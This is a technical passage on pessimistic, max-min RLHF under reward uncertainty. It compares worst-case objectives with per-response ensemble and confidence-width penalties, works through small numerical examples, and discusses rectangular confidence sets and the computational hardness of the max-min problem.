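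Zhu and colleagues also show that no other method can have a much better rate. Consider all problems in which the norm that measures coverage of the best policy is at most $\Lambda$. If $d$ exceeds 6, $\Lambda$ is at least 2 and $N$ is large enough, every method of choosing a policy from the comparisons loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$ on some problem in this family. The max-min policy matches this rate, although the constants can be far apart because its bound includes the factor $1/\gamma$ from the radius.

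### Coverage coefficients

Zhan and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward functions that need not be linear. Their measure of coverage compares two errors of a candidate reward function $r$: how much it underrates $\pi$ relative to the baseline, and how far it is off on the kinds of pairs that annotators judged. Let $g_r$ be the reward gap that $r$ assigns to a pair and $g^*$ the true gap. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is

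$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{D(\pi;r^*)-D(\pi;r)}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(g^*-g_r)^2\big]}}\right\},$$

where the expectation is over pairs drawn in the same way as the data. If the coefficient is 2, a function with a typical error of 0.1 on such pairs can underrate the policy by at most 0.2. Functions that overrate $\pi$ do not increase the coefficient, because the proof only needs the worst-case value of $\pi$ not to be too low.

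The proof has two steps. The likelihood set contains $r^*$, and every member of the set has a small typical error on the compared pairs. Multiplying that error by $C(\pi)$ bounds how much any member can underrate $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

$$J(\pi;r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal G}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N_{\mathcal G}$ is the bracketing number from the previous section, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the coefficient, so a policy with a coefficient of 10 needs 100 times as many as a policy with a coefficient of 1.

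No one can calculate the coefficient exactly, because its definition contains the true reward, but it has useful upper bounds. If the baseline has the same distribution as one side of the comparisons, and $\pi$ gives no response more than $k$ times as often as the other side does, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt k$. For linear rewards, a version of the coefficient based on the actual comparisons is at most $\|u\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which developers can calculate from the features. This second bound can be finite even when $k$ is infinite, as with response D above.

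In the example of correct and polite answers, the coefficient is 1 for the policy that always gives the correct, polite answer. It is infinite for the policy that always gives the correct but rude answer, because a reward function can be wrong about politeness without misjudging any of the compared pairs.

In a related setting, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a bound for maximising the learned reward that depends on the worst coverage of any policy the method might choose. Its bound for pessimism needs coverage of only the best policy, but pessimism is harder to implement. The size of the penalty can depend on how far the true reward lies from the nearest function in the class. That distance is unknown, and a worst-case allowance for it can be far too large.

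### Why whole responses need coverage

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually measure coverage step by step, by checking whether the data contain each action in each state often enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is not sufficient when people compare whole sequences of actions, even if the true reward is the sum of the rewards for each step.

The proof uses an example that works for any response with two parts, each written in style A or style B. Suppose annotators only see mixed responses, AB and BA. One possible reward function gives 1 for each part in style A and 0 for each part in style B, and the other does the reverse. A mixed response earns 1 under both functions, so annotators are equally likely to prefer AB or BA whichever function is true, and their comparisons can't be used to tell the two functions apart.

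The best response is AA under one reward function and BB under the other, and each earns a reward of 2. Any policy's values under the two functions add up to 2, while the best possible values add up to 4. The policy therefore falls short of the best possible values by a total of 2, and by at least 1 under at least one of the functions, however many comparisons there are. Step-by-step coverage still looks good, because each style makes up half the data in each position. If the set contains both functions and the mixed responses are the baseline, the highest worst-case value is 0, which the policy can get by giving mixed responses.

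Coverage of whole sequences is hard to achieve when sequences are long. Suppose the data were collected by choosing uniformly between two actions at each of 20 steps. A policy that always takes the same action is twice as likely as the data-collecting policy to take it at any given step, but about a million times as likely to produce the complete sequence. Zhan and colleagues show that dependence on this larger ratio is unavoidable without further assumptions about the reward. One such assumption is that the reward is linear in a set of features, which lets comparisons of some responses provide evidence about others.

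### How the objective differs from related ones

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a similar name and formula, but its aim is fairness. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe it as fitting a separate reward function to each group of people, then maximising expected reward minus a KL penalty for the group where that quantity is lowest. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two reward functions in the example with actions A and B would describe two groups who want different things, and the coin toss would be a compromise between them.

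The two objectives respond differently to more data. As comparisons accumulate, a confidence set shrinks towards a single function if the data cover the differences that matter, and the max-min objective becomes ordinary maximisation. More comparisons do not remove disagreement between groups, because each group's function correctly describes that group. The level of each group's reward is also arbitrary, so the convention for setting levels can affect which group counts as worst off.

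MaxMin-RLHF still needs a separate remedy for estimation error. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive text and a minority that preferred concise text. The minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the population before the method brought the minority's scores close to the majority's. A group's reward is poorly estimated when there are few comparisons from that group, so Mukherjee and colleagues discuss confidence sets around each group's reward as well as the minimum over groups.

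In robust control, the uncertainty is often about the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A policy can sometimes learn about the dynamics while it acts. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a rewarding state and the other never does, but it isn't known in advance which is which. If rewards lose 10 per cent of their value per step, the best policy that ignores its history has a worst-case value of about 2.4. A policy that uses the result of its first action has a worst-case value of about 4.3.

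The dynamics are known when a language model writes a single answer, since the next state is the text so far plus the next word or word fragment. They are usually unknown for an agent that acts on websites or in the physical world. Zhan and colleagues cover this case by letting the adversary choose both the dynamics and the reward from sets consistent with the data. Their bound then has a second term that depends on how well the data cover the states and actions the comparison policy visits.

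Exploration uses the same confidence sets to favour uncertain options instead of penalising them. An algorithm that can collect new data benefits from trying these options, so it usually rates them by a high estimate, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

*OPRIDE* (2026) combines the two attitudes. It uses pessimistic estimates to narrow down the policies that might be optimal, then collects comparisons between the two policies whose relative value varies most across the reward functions in the set. In the example of correct and polite answers, it would compare a polite answer with a rude one, which is the comparison annotators had never made. The max-min objective provides no way to collect more data, so a policy trained on it mostly avoids rude answers.

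### The objection that the worst case is too gloomy

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly measured actions even when their true value might be high. Suppose that in the politeness example people dislike polite answers, with a weight of −2 for politeness and 1 for correctness, which is inside the set. The correct, rude answer then beats the baseline by 3, while the max-min policy beats the baseline by only 1.05.

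If the weight of politeness is +1 instead, which is also inside the set, the rude answer is no better than the baseline, and the max-min policy beats the rude answer by 0.97. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would prefer the rude answer, because its average advantage over the baseline is 1.5, compared with 1.01 for the max-min policy. The max-min objective doesn't use such probabilities. The comparisons provide no reason to think the cases equally likely. The learned weight of −0.5 is halfway between them only because of where training started.

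The main reply is that the objective limits how badly caution can turn out. The baseline has an advantage of exactly zero over itself under every reward function, so its worst-case value is zero. If a policy can reproduce the baseline, using it as the comparison policy in the guarantee gives

$$J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \ge\ J(\mu;r^*).$$

When the true reward is in the set, the max-min policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline on average. The rude answer has no such guarantee, and some functions in the set put it 0.51 below the baseline. Zhan and colleagues recommend drawing the baseline from the data, partly because the policy is then at least as good as the responses annotators saw. If developers estimate the baseline's expected reward from a sample of size $N$, the guarantee weakens by a small amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

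The guarantee becomes slightly stronger if the baseline is the reference policy and developers keep the usual KL penalty. The reference policy then scores zero on the full objective, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. Its true reward must therefore exceed the reference policy's by at least $\beta$ times the divergence between the two. Optimisation can move the policy far from the reference only if the gain in reward is at least as large as the penalty under every function in the set.

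The guarantee holds only on average over prompts, so the policy may do worse than the baseline on some of them. It is also of little use if the baseline is poor, and it is stronger only when the data covers a better policy well.

The worst-case value is also less pessimistic for the chosen policy than for most others, because the objective favours policies on which the reward functions in the set agree. In the politeness example, these functions put the chosen policy's advantage between 0.81 and 1.22. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a case with two actions and two possible worlds in which caution is clearly worthwhile, since choosing by the worst case gives up a negligible amount in one world to avoid a loss of 1 in the other. The politeness example is less favourable, since caution gives up 1.95 in one case and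 avoids a loss of 0.97 in the other. Developers who care more about missed gains than about falling below the baseline could instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best policy under any function in the set.

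## Why penalising each response solves a different problem

Most practical methods for handling an uncertain reward lower the learned reward of each response by a per-sample penalty that depends on how uncertain that reward is. They then train the policy on the lowered rewards as usual, without computing the worst-case value of the whole policy. The penalty takes little compute and often helps, but the resulting policy is not necessarily the one with the highest worst-case value.

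### Penalties from ensembles and confidence widths

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that do the same job. They trained five models on the same comparisons and changed only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Let $r_1,\dots,r_K$ be the members and $\bar r$ their mean. One of their rules subtracts a multiple $\eta$ of the variance across the members:

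$$\bar r(x,y)-\eta\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Another rule uses the lowest score that any member gives the response, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$.

Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With $\eta=0.5$, the variance rule lowers the reward to 0.68, while the minimum rule lowers it to −1. The variance rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean and the minimum by 10 but the variance by 100, so a value of $\eta$ that suits one reward model may not suit another.

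Coste and colleagues tested both rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward, and in some runs they mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the true reward.

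Part of the benefit came from averaging rather than pessimism. In best-of-$n$ sampling with noisy labels, the mean, the variance rule and the minimum all raised the final true reward by up to about 75 per cent over a single model. The clearest sign that pessimism mattered comes from reinforcement learning with noisy labels. When the policy maximised the mean, it moved towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold. Under the variance rule, the variance grew by only about 20 per cent.

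A third kind of penalty comes from a confidence set. For a linear reward with the ellipsoid described earlier, write $A=\Sigma+\lambda I$. The lowest reward that any member of the set gives a single response is

$$\hat\theta^\top\phi(x,y)-f\,\|\phi(x,y)\|_{A^{-1}},$$

which is the estimate minus an uncertainty width. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a bound of this type to best-of-$n$ sampling, choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound. It uses a large-sample approximation for the width instead of a formula with an unknown constant, and proves that the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size.

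Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the ensemble rules from one formula. They treat the reward of each response as a random quantity with a distribution, and let an adversary distort that distribution at a cost of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the original. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

$$-\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\tau}\big].$$

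The formula gives the mean when $\tau$ is very large, because the adversary can change almost nothing, and the minimum as $\tau$ approaches zero. For a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the variance rule with $\eta=1/(2\tau)$.

The variance rule can be inaccurate when the ensemble's scores are not normally distributed. In the example with ten members, $\tau=0.25$ gives −0.60 by the exact formula but −1.48 by the variance rule, which is lower than any member's score. With $\eta=0.5$, the variance rule gave 0.68, well above the score of the two sceptical members. Unlike the minimum, then, the variance rule can give a score above or below the worst case within the ensemble.

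All these rules treat each response separately, so the adversary, where there is one, may use contradictory reward functions for different responses.

### The average of the minima and the minimum of the average

To compare this with the max-min objective, let $h_r(x,y)$ be the reward of a response under $r$ minus the expected reward of the baseline responses to the same prompt. A policy's advantage $D(\pi;r)$ is the average of $h_r(x,y)$ over the prompts and the policy's responses. Let

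$$h^-(x,y)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}h_r(x,y)$$

be the lowest value that any function in the confidence set gives that response.

Every function $r$ in the set satisfies $h_r(x,y)\ge h^-(x,y)$ for every response, by the definition of a minimum. Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives $D(\pi;r)\ge\mathbb E[h^-(x,y)]$. This holds for every $r$ in the set, including the one that is worst for the policy, so

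$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{r\in\mathcal R}h_r(x,y)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E\big[h_r(x,y)\big]=\underline D(\pi).$$

The left side is the value that per-response pessimism assigns to the policy, and the right side is the policy's worst-case value. They are equal only if a single function in the set gives every one of the policy's responses its lowest value.

For linear rewards and an ellipsoid, let $u(x,y)$ be the features of a response minus the average features of the baseline responses to that prompt. Both sides contain the same learned advantage, $\hat\theta^\top\mathbb E[u]$. They differ in what they subtract, and the inequality becomes

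$$\big\|\mathbb E[u]\big\|_{A^{-1}}\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[\|u\|_{A^{-1}}\big].$$

The length of the average of several vectors is at most the average of their lengths. Lemma 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues amounts to this inequality, and its proof bounds the same estimation error in two ways. Averaging the features before bounding the error gives the length of the average, while bounding each response's error before averaging gives the average of the lengths.

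The gap between the two can be large. Average squared length splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\|u\|^2_{A^{-1}}\big]=\big\|\mathbb E[u]\big\|^2_{A^{-1}}+\mathbb E\big[\|u-\mathbb E[u]\|^2_{A^{-1}}\big].$$

The last term measures how much the policy's responses differ from one another. Per-response pessimism counts this variety as uncertainty, but the max-min objective does not. Suppose a policy answers 100 equally common prompts, and each answer depends on a different uncertain feature, so the vectors $u$ are at right angles. If each vector has length 1, their mean has length 0.1, so with the same radius the per-response penalty is ten times the max-min penalty.

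The gap nearly disappears when a policy exploits the same error everywhere. If the reward model overrates long answers and the policy has learned to make every answer long, the vectors $u$ point in roughly the same direction. Their average is then about as long as a typical $u$, so both methods penalise the policy about equally.

### Two prompts with opposite errors

A small example shows how the two objectives can lead to different policies. Half the users ask a legal question and half want to chat. For each prompt, the policy can give a baseline answer, which scores 0, or a new one. Both new answers are more helpful than the baseline, but the legal answer is more formal, with features $(1,2)$, and the chat answer is less formal, with features $(1,-2)$. The estimated weights are 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for formality, and the true weights may lie within a Euclidean distance of 1 from that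 estimate.

| New answers the policy gives | Average features | Learned advantage | Worst-case value | Average of per-response minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the legal answer | (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | −0.368 | −0.368 |
| Only the chat answer | (0.5, −1) | 0.75 | −0.368 | −0.368 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.736 |

Each new answer has a learned reward of 1.5 and a feature vector of length $\sqrt5\approx2.236$. With a per-response penalty, each scores $1.5-2.236=-0.736$, so both rank below the baseline.

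The max-min objective accepts both the legal answer and the chat answer. To minimise the reward of the legal answer, the adversary needs weights of about $(1.05,-0.89)$, which mean that people dislike formality. For the chat answer, it needs about $(1.05,0.89)$, which mean that people like formality. No single reward function in the set minimises both rewards. When the policy gives both answers, formality cancels out of the average, so the adversary can only reduce the weight of helpfulness from 1.5 to 0.5.

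Fixed penalties on each response cannot reproduce these worst-case values. With fixed penalties, a policy's value is the sum of the contributions from its responses. To match the two middle rows, each contribution must be −0.368, so giving both answers would have a value of −0.736, but its worst-case value is 0.5.

A fixed penalty can select the right policy here. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each new answer leaves 0.5, so the policy gives both answers. But the right penalty depends on the rest of the policy and on the mix of prompts. If every user asked the legal question, the formal answer would have a worst-case value of −0.736, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 to rule it out. If 80 per cent asked it, the max-min policy would always give the informal answer to the chat prompt and give the formal answer to about a third of the legal questions. Finding the right penalties therefore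 requires solving the max-min problem or something equivalent.

### Rectangular sets

Penalising each response is exactly right when the confidence set is rectangular, meaning that each response's reward may take its worst value independently of every other response's. Grand-Clément gives a test for the corresponding property in robust control, and it carries over to rewards. If the set is rectangular, any function that takes each response's score from one of two functions in the set is also in the set. The adversary can then choose a function that gives every response its lowest score, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

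The ellipsoid in the example fails this test. Combining the lowest scores gives a function that scores both new answers −0.736. Only the weights $(-0.736,0)$ produce both scores, and they lie 2.236 from the estimate, so the combined function is outside the set.

Grand-Clément also distinguishes sets that are rectangular over states from sets that are rectangular over states and actions. Here, with a set of the first type, the adversary can choose a reward function separately for each prompt but must use the same one for all responses to that prompt. In the earlier example, where A and B are worth 1 and 0 or the reverse, the coin toss is then still worth 1/2. With a set of the second type, the adversary can choose separately for each response, so A, B and the coin toss are all worth 0.

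Rectangularity over responses therefore removes two features of the max-min problem from the previous section. Randomising no longer helps, because each response has a fixed lowest score and the policy can give the response whose lowest score is highest. The best response to one prompt also no longer depends on how common the other prompts are.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use a rectangular set directly. They allow the reward of each response to lie anywhere within $\kappa(x,y)$ of its estimate. The worst case for every policy puts all the rewards at the bottom of their intervals, so with the usual KL penalty the exact solution is

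$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The penalised policy is the ordinary policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled, so a developer who already has the ordinary policy does not need to retrain it. With $\beta=0.5$, a response with a width of $\kappa(x,y)=1$ becomes about 7.4 times less likely relative to a response whose reward is certain. In a simulated grid with safe and risky moves, the method earned 6.9 per cent more reward than the unpenalised version and broke 73 per cent fewer constraints.

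For each prompt, Ahmed and colleagues construct an ellipsoid of reward values from the numbers of comparisons between responses, and set $\kappa(x,y)$ to the furthest that the ellipsoid extends from its centre in each response's reward. The resulting intervals form the smallest box around the ellipsoid. Subtracting the penalty gives the exact worst-case value over the box, but only a lower bound on the worst-case value over the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the corners of the box are $\sqrt d$ times as far from the centre as the sphere's surface is. With 100 dimensions, the box therefore includes reward functions ten times as far from the estimate as any that the ellipsoid allows.

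This change is easy to make without noticing. Miao and colleagues begin with an ellipsoidal confidence set over the weights of a linear reward and state an objective that uses the worst reward in the set. They then solve the inner minimisation separately for each training input. Each input can therefore have a different worst-case reward, which is equivalent to replacing the ellipsoid with a larger, rectangular set.

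### Minimising over scores or over whole ensemble members

The same choice arises with an ensemble. Coste and colleagues take the minimum separately for each response. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to maximise a policy's worst-case improvement across a family of reward models, with improvement under each model measured for the policy as a whole. The paper reports results similar to those of ordinary preference training when the comparison data are unbiased, and better results when the data are biased.

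Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two equally common prompts, each with a baseline answer worth 0 and one new answer.

| | New answer to prompt 1 | New answer to prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest score for each answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Taking the minimum for each response scores both new answers below the baseline, so the policy gives neither. If the minimum is instead taken over whole reward functions, the pair of new answers has a value of 1, and the policy gives both. The per-response rule therefore gives up an average gain of 1 if either reward function is correct. The bottom row combines the lower score from each reward function, and neither function assigns both of those scores.

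Minimising for each response can be more accurate than minimising over whole members when neither member is correct. Suppose both new answers are really worth −1, and each member overrates a different one and scores the other correctly. The minimum over whole members then overstates the policy's value by 2, while the minimum for each response is exactly right. Minimising over whole members gives a valid lower bound only if at least one member does not overrate the policy on average. Minimising for each response gives a valid bound under the weaker condition that, for every response, at least one member does not overrate it. Coste and colleagues use a similar argument to support the minimum rule. The argument has some force in practice, because nobody can guarantee that one of five neural networks is correct everywhere.

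The size of the ensemble also affects the two minima differently. If the members' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 below the true reward, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. If the errors are also independent between responses, a member's average over 10,000 responses has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the lowest of five such averages is only about 0.012 too low. Errors that the responses share, such as a bias towards long responses, do not average out this way.

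Both minima depend on the overall level of each member's scores. Suppose member 1 gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 0, and member 2 gives them 0 and 0.5. Adding 10 to both of member 2's scores changes no comparison probability, but member 1's scores are then the lowest for both responses, so both minima favour A. Subtracting 10 instead makes member 2's scores the lowest, so both minima favour B. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this by centring the scores before taking the minimum for each response. Its members are policies trained on comparisons, and a response's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the member to its probability under the reference policy. The method subtracts from each score the member's average score for responses to the same prompt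 in data not used to train that member.

### How far Lemma 4.2 reaches

Zhang and colleagues use Lemma 4.2 to compare their objective with the ensemble methods of Coste and colleagues and others, and conclude that theirs is less conservative. The inequality is correct, but it assumes the same ellipsoid and the same radius on both sides. The ensemble methods subtract a variance, not the width of an ellipsoid, and developers tune its coefficient by experiment. With a small enough coefficient, the penalty can be less conservative than the max-min objective.

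In the example with the legal question, a per-response penalty with a radius below 0.67 accepts both new answers, just as the max-min objective does with a radius of 1. A similar inequality holds for ensembles, since the variance of the members' average rewards is at most the average of the variances across members for each response. This inequality also compares the methods only when their coefficients are equal.

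The coefficients used in practice are often far from what a theory would suggest. Hahami and colleagues propose setting $\tau$ equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$ by default, although they note that the two play different roles. With $\beta=0.01$, the coefficient on the variance is then 50. Coste and colleagues used coefficients of 0.1 in one set of reinforcement learning runs and 0.5 in best-of-$n$ sampling, and found that most reasonable values worked well. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning may be compensating for ensembles whose variance poorly measures the real uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also tune their radius, choosing its square from 1, 5, 10 and 15.

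A better argument for the max-min objective is that no amount of tuning lets a per-response penalty distinguish errors that cancel from errors that add up. Suppose the second prompt also calls for a formal answer, so that both new answers have features $(1,2)$. Their learned rewards and the lengths of their feature vectors are the same as before, so any penalty that depends only on these quantities is the same in both cases. The max-min objective accepts the formal and informal answers together, with a value of 0.5, but rejects the two formal answers, whose value would be −0.736. A per-response penalty small enough to accept the first pair also accepts the second, and the policy could then do much worse than the baseline on both prompts if people dislike formality.

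The lemma also compares the values that the two methods assign to a policy, but assigning every policy a lower value does not always lead to a more cautious choice. Suppose annotators have compared two responses only with each other. The learned gap between them is 0.2, but the true gap could be anything from −0.8 to 1.2. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero gives estimates of 0.1 and −0.1, each with a width of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both leaves the gap at 0.2, so the policy still chooses the first response, as it would without the penalty.

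With an even mix of the two responses as the baseline, the max-min objective is more cautious. Its worst-case value is −0.4 for always giving the first response and 0 for keeping the even mix. The per-response method gives the even mix a value of −0.5, because it lets the adversary underrate both responses at once, even though their rewards must sum to zero. It therefore no longer guarantees doing at least as well as the baseline. The guarantee still holds if the baseline always gives the same response to a prompt and the method penalises differences from that response, because the baseline then scores zero.

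### The case for penalising each response

Per-sample penalties are easier to use because a response's adjusted reward does not depend on the policy. A developer can compute it once and use it with ordinary reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. In the max-min problem, the penalty depends on the policy's average features, so it changes as the policy trains. With the ellipsoid, the per-sample penalty adds a matrix calculation of about $d^2$ steps per response, or 17 million when there are $d = 4{,}096$ features. This is far less computation than running a reward model with billions of parameters. Ensembles take more compute because every member has to score every response.

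Per-sample penalties also come with a guarantee when the widths are valid. If the true reward lies in the ellipsoid, the average of the per-response minima is a lower bound on the policy's true advantage. By the argument in the previous section, the policy that maximises this bound falls short of any other policy $\pi$ by at most

$$2f\,\mathbb E\big[\|u\|_{A^{-1}}\big],$$

where the average is over the responses of $\pi$. This is weaker than the max-min bound, which has the length of the average vector in place of the average length, but it still does not depend on uncertainty about responses that $\pi$ never gives.

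The widths from an ensemble are harder to trust. In the earlier example, annotators never compared a polite answer with a rude one, so the fitted weight of politeness depended on where training started. If five models start with politeness weights close to zero, they will all finish with weights close to zero and give rude answers similar scores, although the data contain no evidence about how to score them. The scores are similar only because the starting points were, so the penalty on rude answers is far too small. A variance estimated from five models is also imprecise, with a relative error of about 71 per cent according to Hahami and colleagues. They also cite findings by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensemble members can share the same failures.

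The most important argument for penalising each response is that a good average can hide bad answers. In the example with two prompts, suppose the true weights are $(1.05,-0.89)$. The policy that gives both new answers beats the baseline by 1.05 on average, which is a success under the max-min objective. But the chat answer is 2.84 better than the baseline and the legal answer is 0.74 worse, so people who want to chat benefit at the expense of people who ask the legal question. Few people would accept that exchange if the prompts concerned drug doses and jokes. A developer who wants every answer to be at least as good as the baseline should treat the per-response minimum as the objective itself, not as an approximation to another objective.

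Penalising each response also protects against changes in what users ask. The worst-case value of 0.5 assumes that the two prompts are equally common. If the policy is trained on that mix but most users then ask the legal question, the errors no longer cancel, and the average can fall below the baseline. A response whose own lowest value is above the baseline still beats it under any mix of prompts, as long as the true reward is in the set.

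## What makes the max-min problem hard to compute

The max-min objective requires a new search for the worst reward function whenever the policy changes, and papers on RLHF often call this search intractable. Sometimes "intractable" means that the problem has more variables than any computer could hold, and sometimes only that nobody knows a method that reliably finds the answer. In the strictest sense, it means that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP. For small problems with simple reward functions, standard software finds the exact max-min policy.

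### When the problem is easy

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the developer knows the dynamics. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the policy's visit frequency, which is the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less if rewards lose value over time. The policy's expected reward is then

$$\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

A policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, but not in its action probabilities. If a policy turns left with probability $p$ and then left again with probability $q$, it completes that path with probability $pq$, and the frequency replaces this product with a single variable. The only constraints on the frequencies are that they are non-negative and that the policy leaves each state as often as it enters it. For a language model that answers single prompts, the frequency of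 prompt $x$ with answer $y$ is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$.

For each reward function, the advantage over the baseline is a linear function of the frequencies. The worst-case value is the lowest of these linear functions, so it is concave, which means that any local maximum is also the global maximum. If the set contains $K$ reward functions and $b_i$ is the baseline's expected reward under $r_i$, the max-min policy solves

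$$\max_{\nu,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)-b_i\quad\text{for }i=1,\dots,K,$$

together with the constraints on the frequencies. This is a linear program, which ordinary solvers handle even with many thousands of variables. Grand-Clément shows that a reward set described by linear inequalities also leads to a linear program, and that one described by finitely many convex constraints usually leads to a convex program. Neither result requires the set to be rectangular.

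The linear program goes back at least to McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. In their example, a robot crosses a building while an adversary hides a sensor in one of four places, facing one of eight directions. The robot's best plan is to pick at random among several routes. McMahan and colleagues point out that the problem is easy because the robot can't detect the sensor. If it could tell when the sensor had seen it, the best plan would depend on everything it had observed so far, and such problems are much harder to solve. RLHF resembles the easy case because the policy gets no feedback about the adversary's choice either.

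Measuring a policy against a baseline can also make the problem hard. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) deals with uncertain dynamics. Finding the worst dynamics for a fixed policy is an ordinary planning problem, but finding the dynamics that most reduce its advantage over a baseline is NP-hard. When only the rewards are uncertain, the baseline's return is also linear in the reward, so subtracting it adds no difficulty.

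Minimising the worst-case regret, the less pessimistic alternative described earlier, is also NP-hard. The adversary then chooses both a reward function and the best policy for it. The best policy's value is the maximum of many linear functions of the reward, so regret is convex in the reward. The adversary must therefore maximise a convex function, which may have many local maxima. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, solve this problem exactly, but their method needs a binary variable for every state-action pair.

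### Neural reward functions make the set non-convex

The log-likelihood is a concave function of the reward gaps. So if rewards are linear in their weights, the weights that fit the data well form a convex set, meaning the average of any two members is also a member. This no longer holds when the reward function is a neural network.

Suppose each response has one feature $z$, and a network with two hidden units gives it the reward

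$$a_1\max(0,w_1z)+a_2\max(0,w_2z).$$

With $w_1=a_1=1$ and $w_2=a_2=-1$, the reward is $z$. Swapping the two units gives $w_1=a_1=-1$ and $w_2=a_2=1$, which leaves the reward unchanged. But averaging the two settings makes every weight zero, so every response gets a reward of zero. If annotators preferred a response with $z=1$ to one with $z=0$ in 73 of 100 comparisons, a slack of 3 allows gaps between 0.46 and 1.57, as before. Both networks are in the set because their gap is 1, but their average is outside it because its gap is 0.

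An adversary that searches such a set by small improvements can stop at a reward function that is worse for the policy than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. The developer then overestimates the policy's worst-case value, and the earlier guarantee no longer holds.

Failing to find the best-fitting reward function is less dangerous. If training stops at a function whose log-likelihood is below the maximum, and the developer measures the slack from there, the set of candidate reward functions grows. The larger set still contains the true reward whenever the original did, so the policy's guarantee still holds, though the policy becomes more conservative.

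Even fitting a reward model is hard in the worst case. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights with the smallest squared error is NP-hard even for a network with a single ReLU, the kind of unit used above. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that training small networks remains hard when the number of inputs is fixed. Developers still train large reward models successfully, so these results are weak evidence about typical cases. Developers can also check a fit by testing the model on held-out comparisons, but they have no similar test for the adversary, because the data don't show whether its search missed a worse reward function.

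### Every step depends on the whole dataset

The log-likelihood is a sum over all the comparisons, so checking whether a reward function belongs to the set means scoring both responses in every comparison. A small random sample is not accurate enough. Suppose annotators made 100,000 comparisons, all between evenly matched responses, and the slack is 16.8. A function at the edge of the set then has a log-likelihood 16.8 below the maximum. If we estimate this shortfall from 256 randomly sampled comparisons, the standard error is about 115, so the estimate is nearly useless for deciding whether the function is in the set.

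The adversary also can't lower the reward of one response in isolation, because all the rewards depend on the same weights. A step that lowers the rewards of the policy's responses also changes how well the reward function fits the comparisons. If the step takes the function outside the set consistent with the data, the adversary has to solve another optimisation problem to bring it back.

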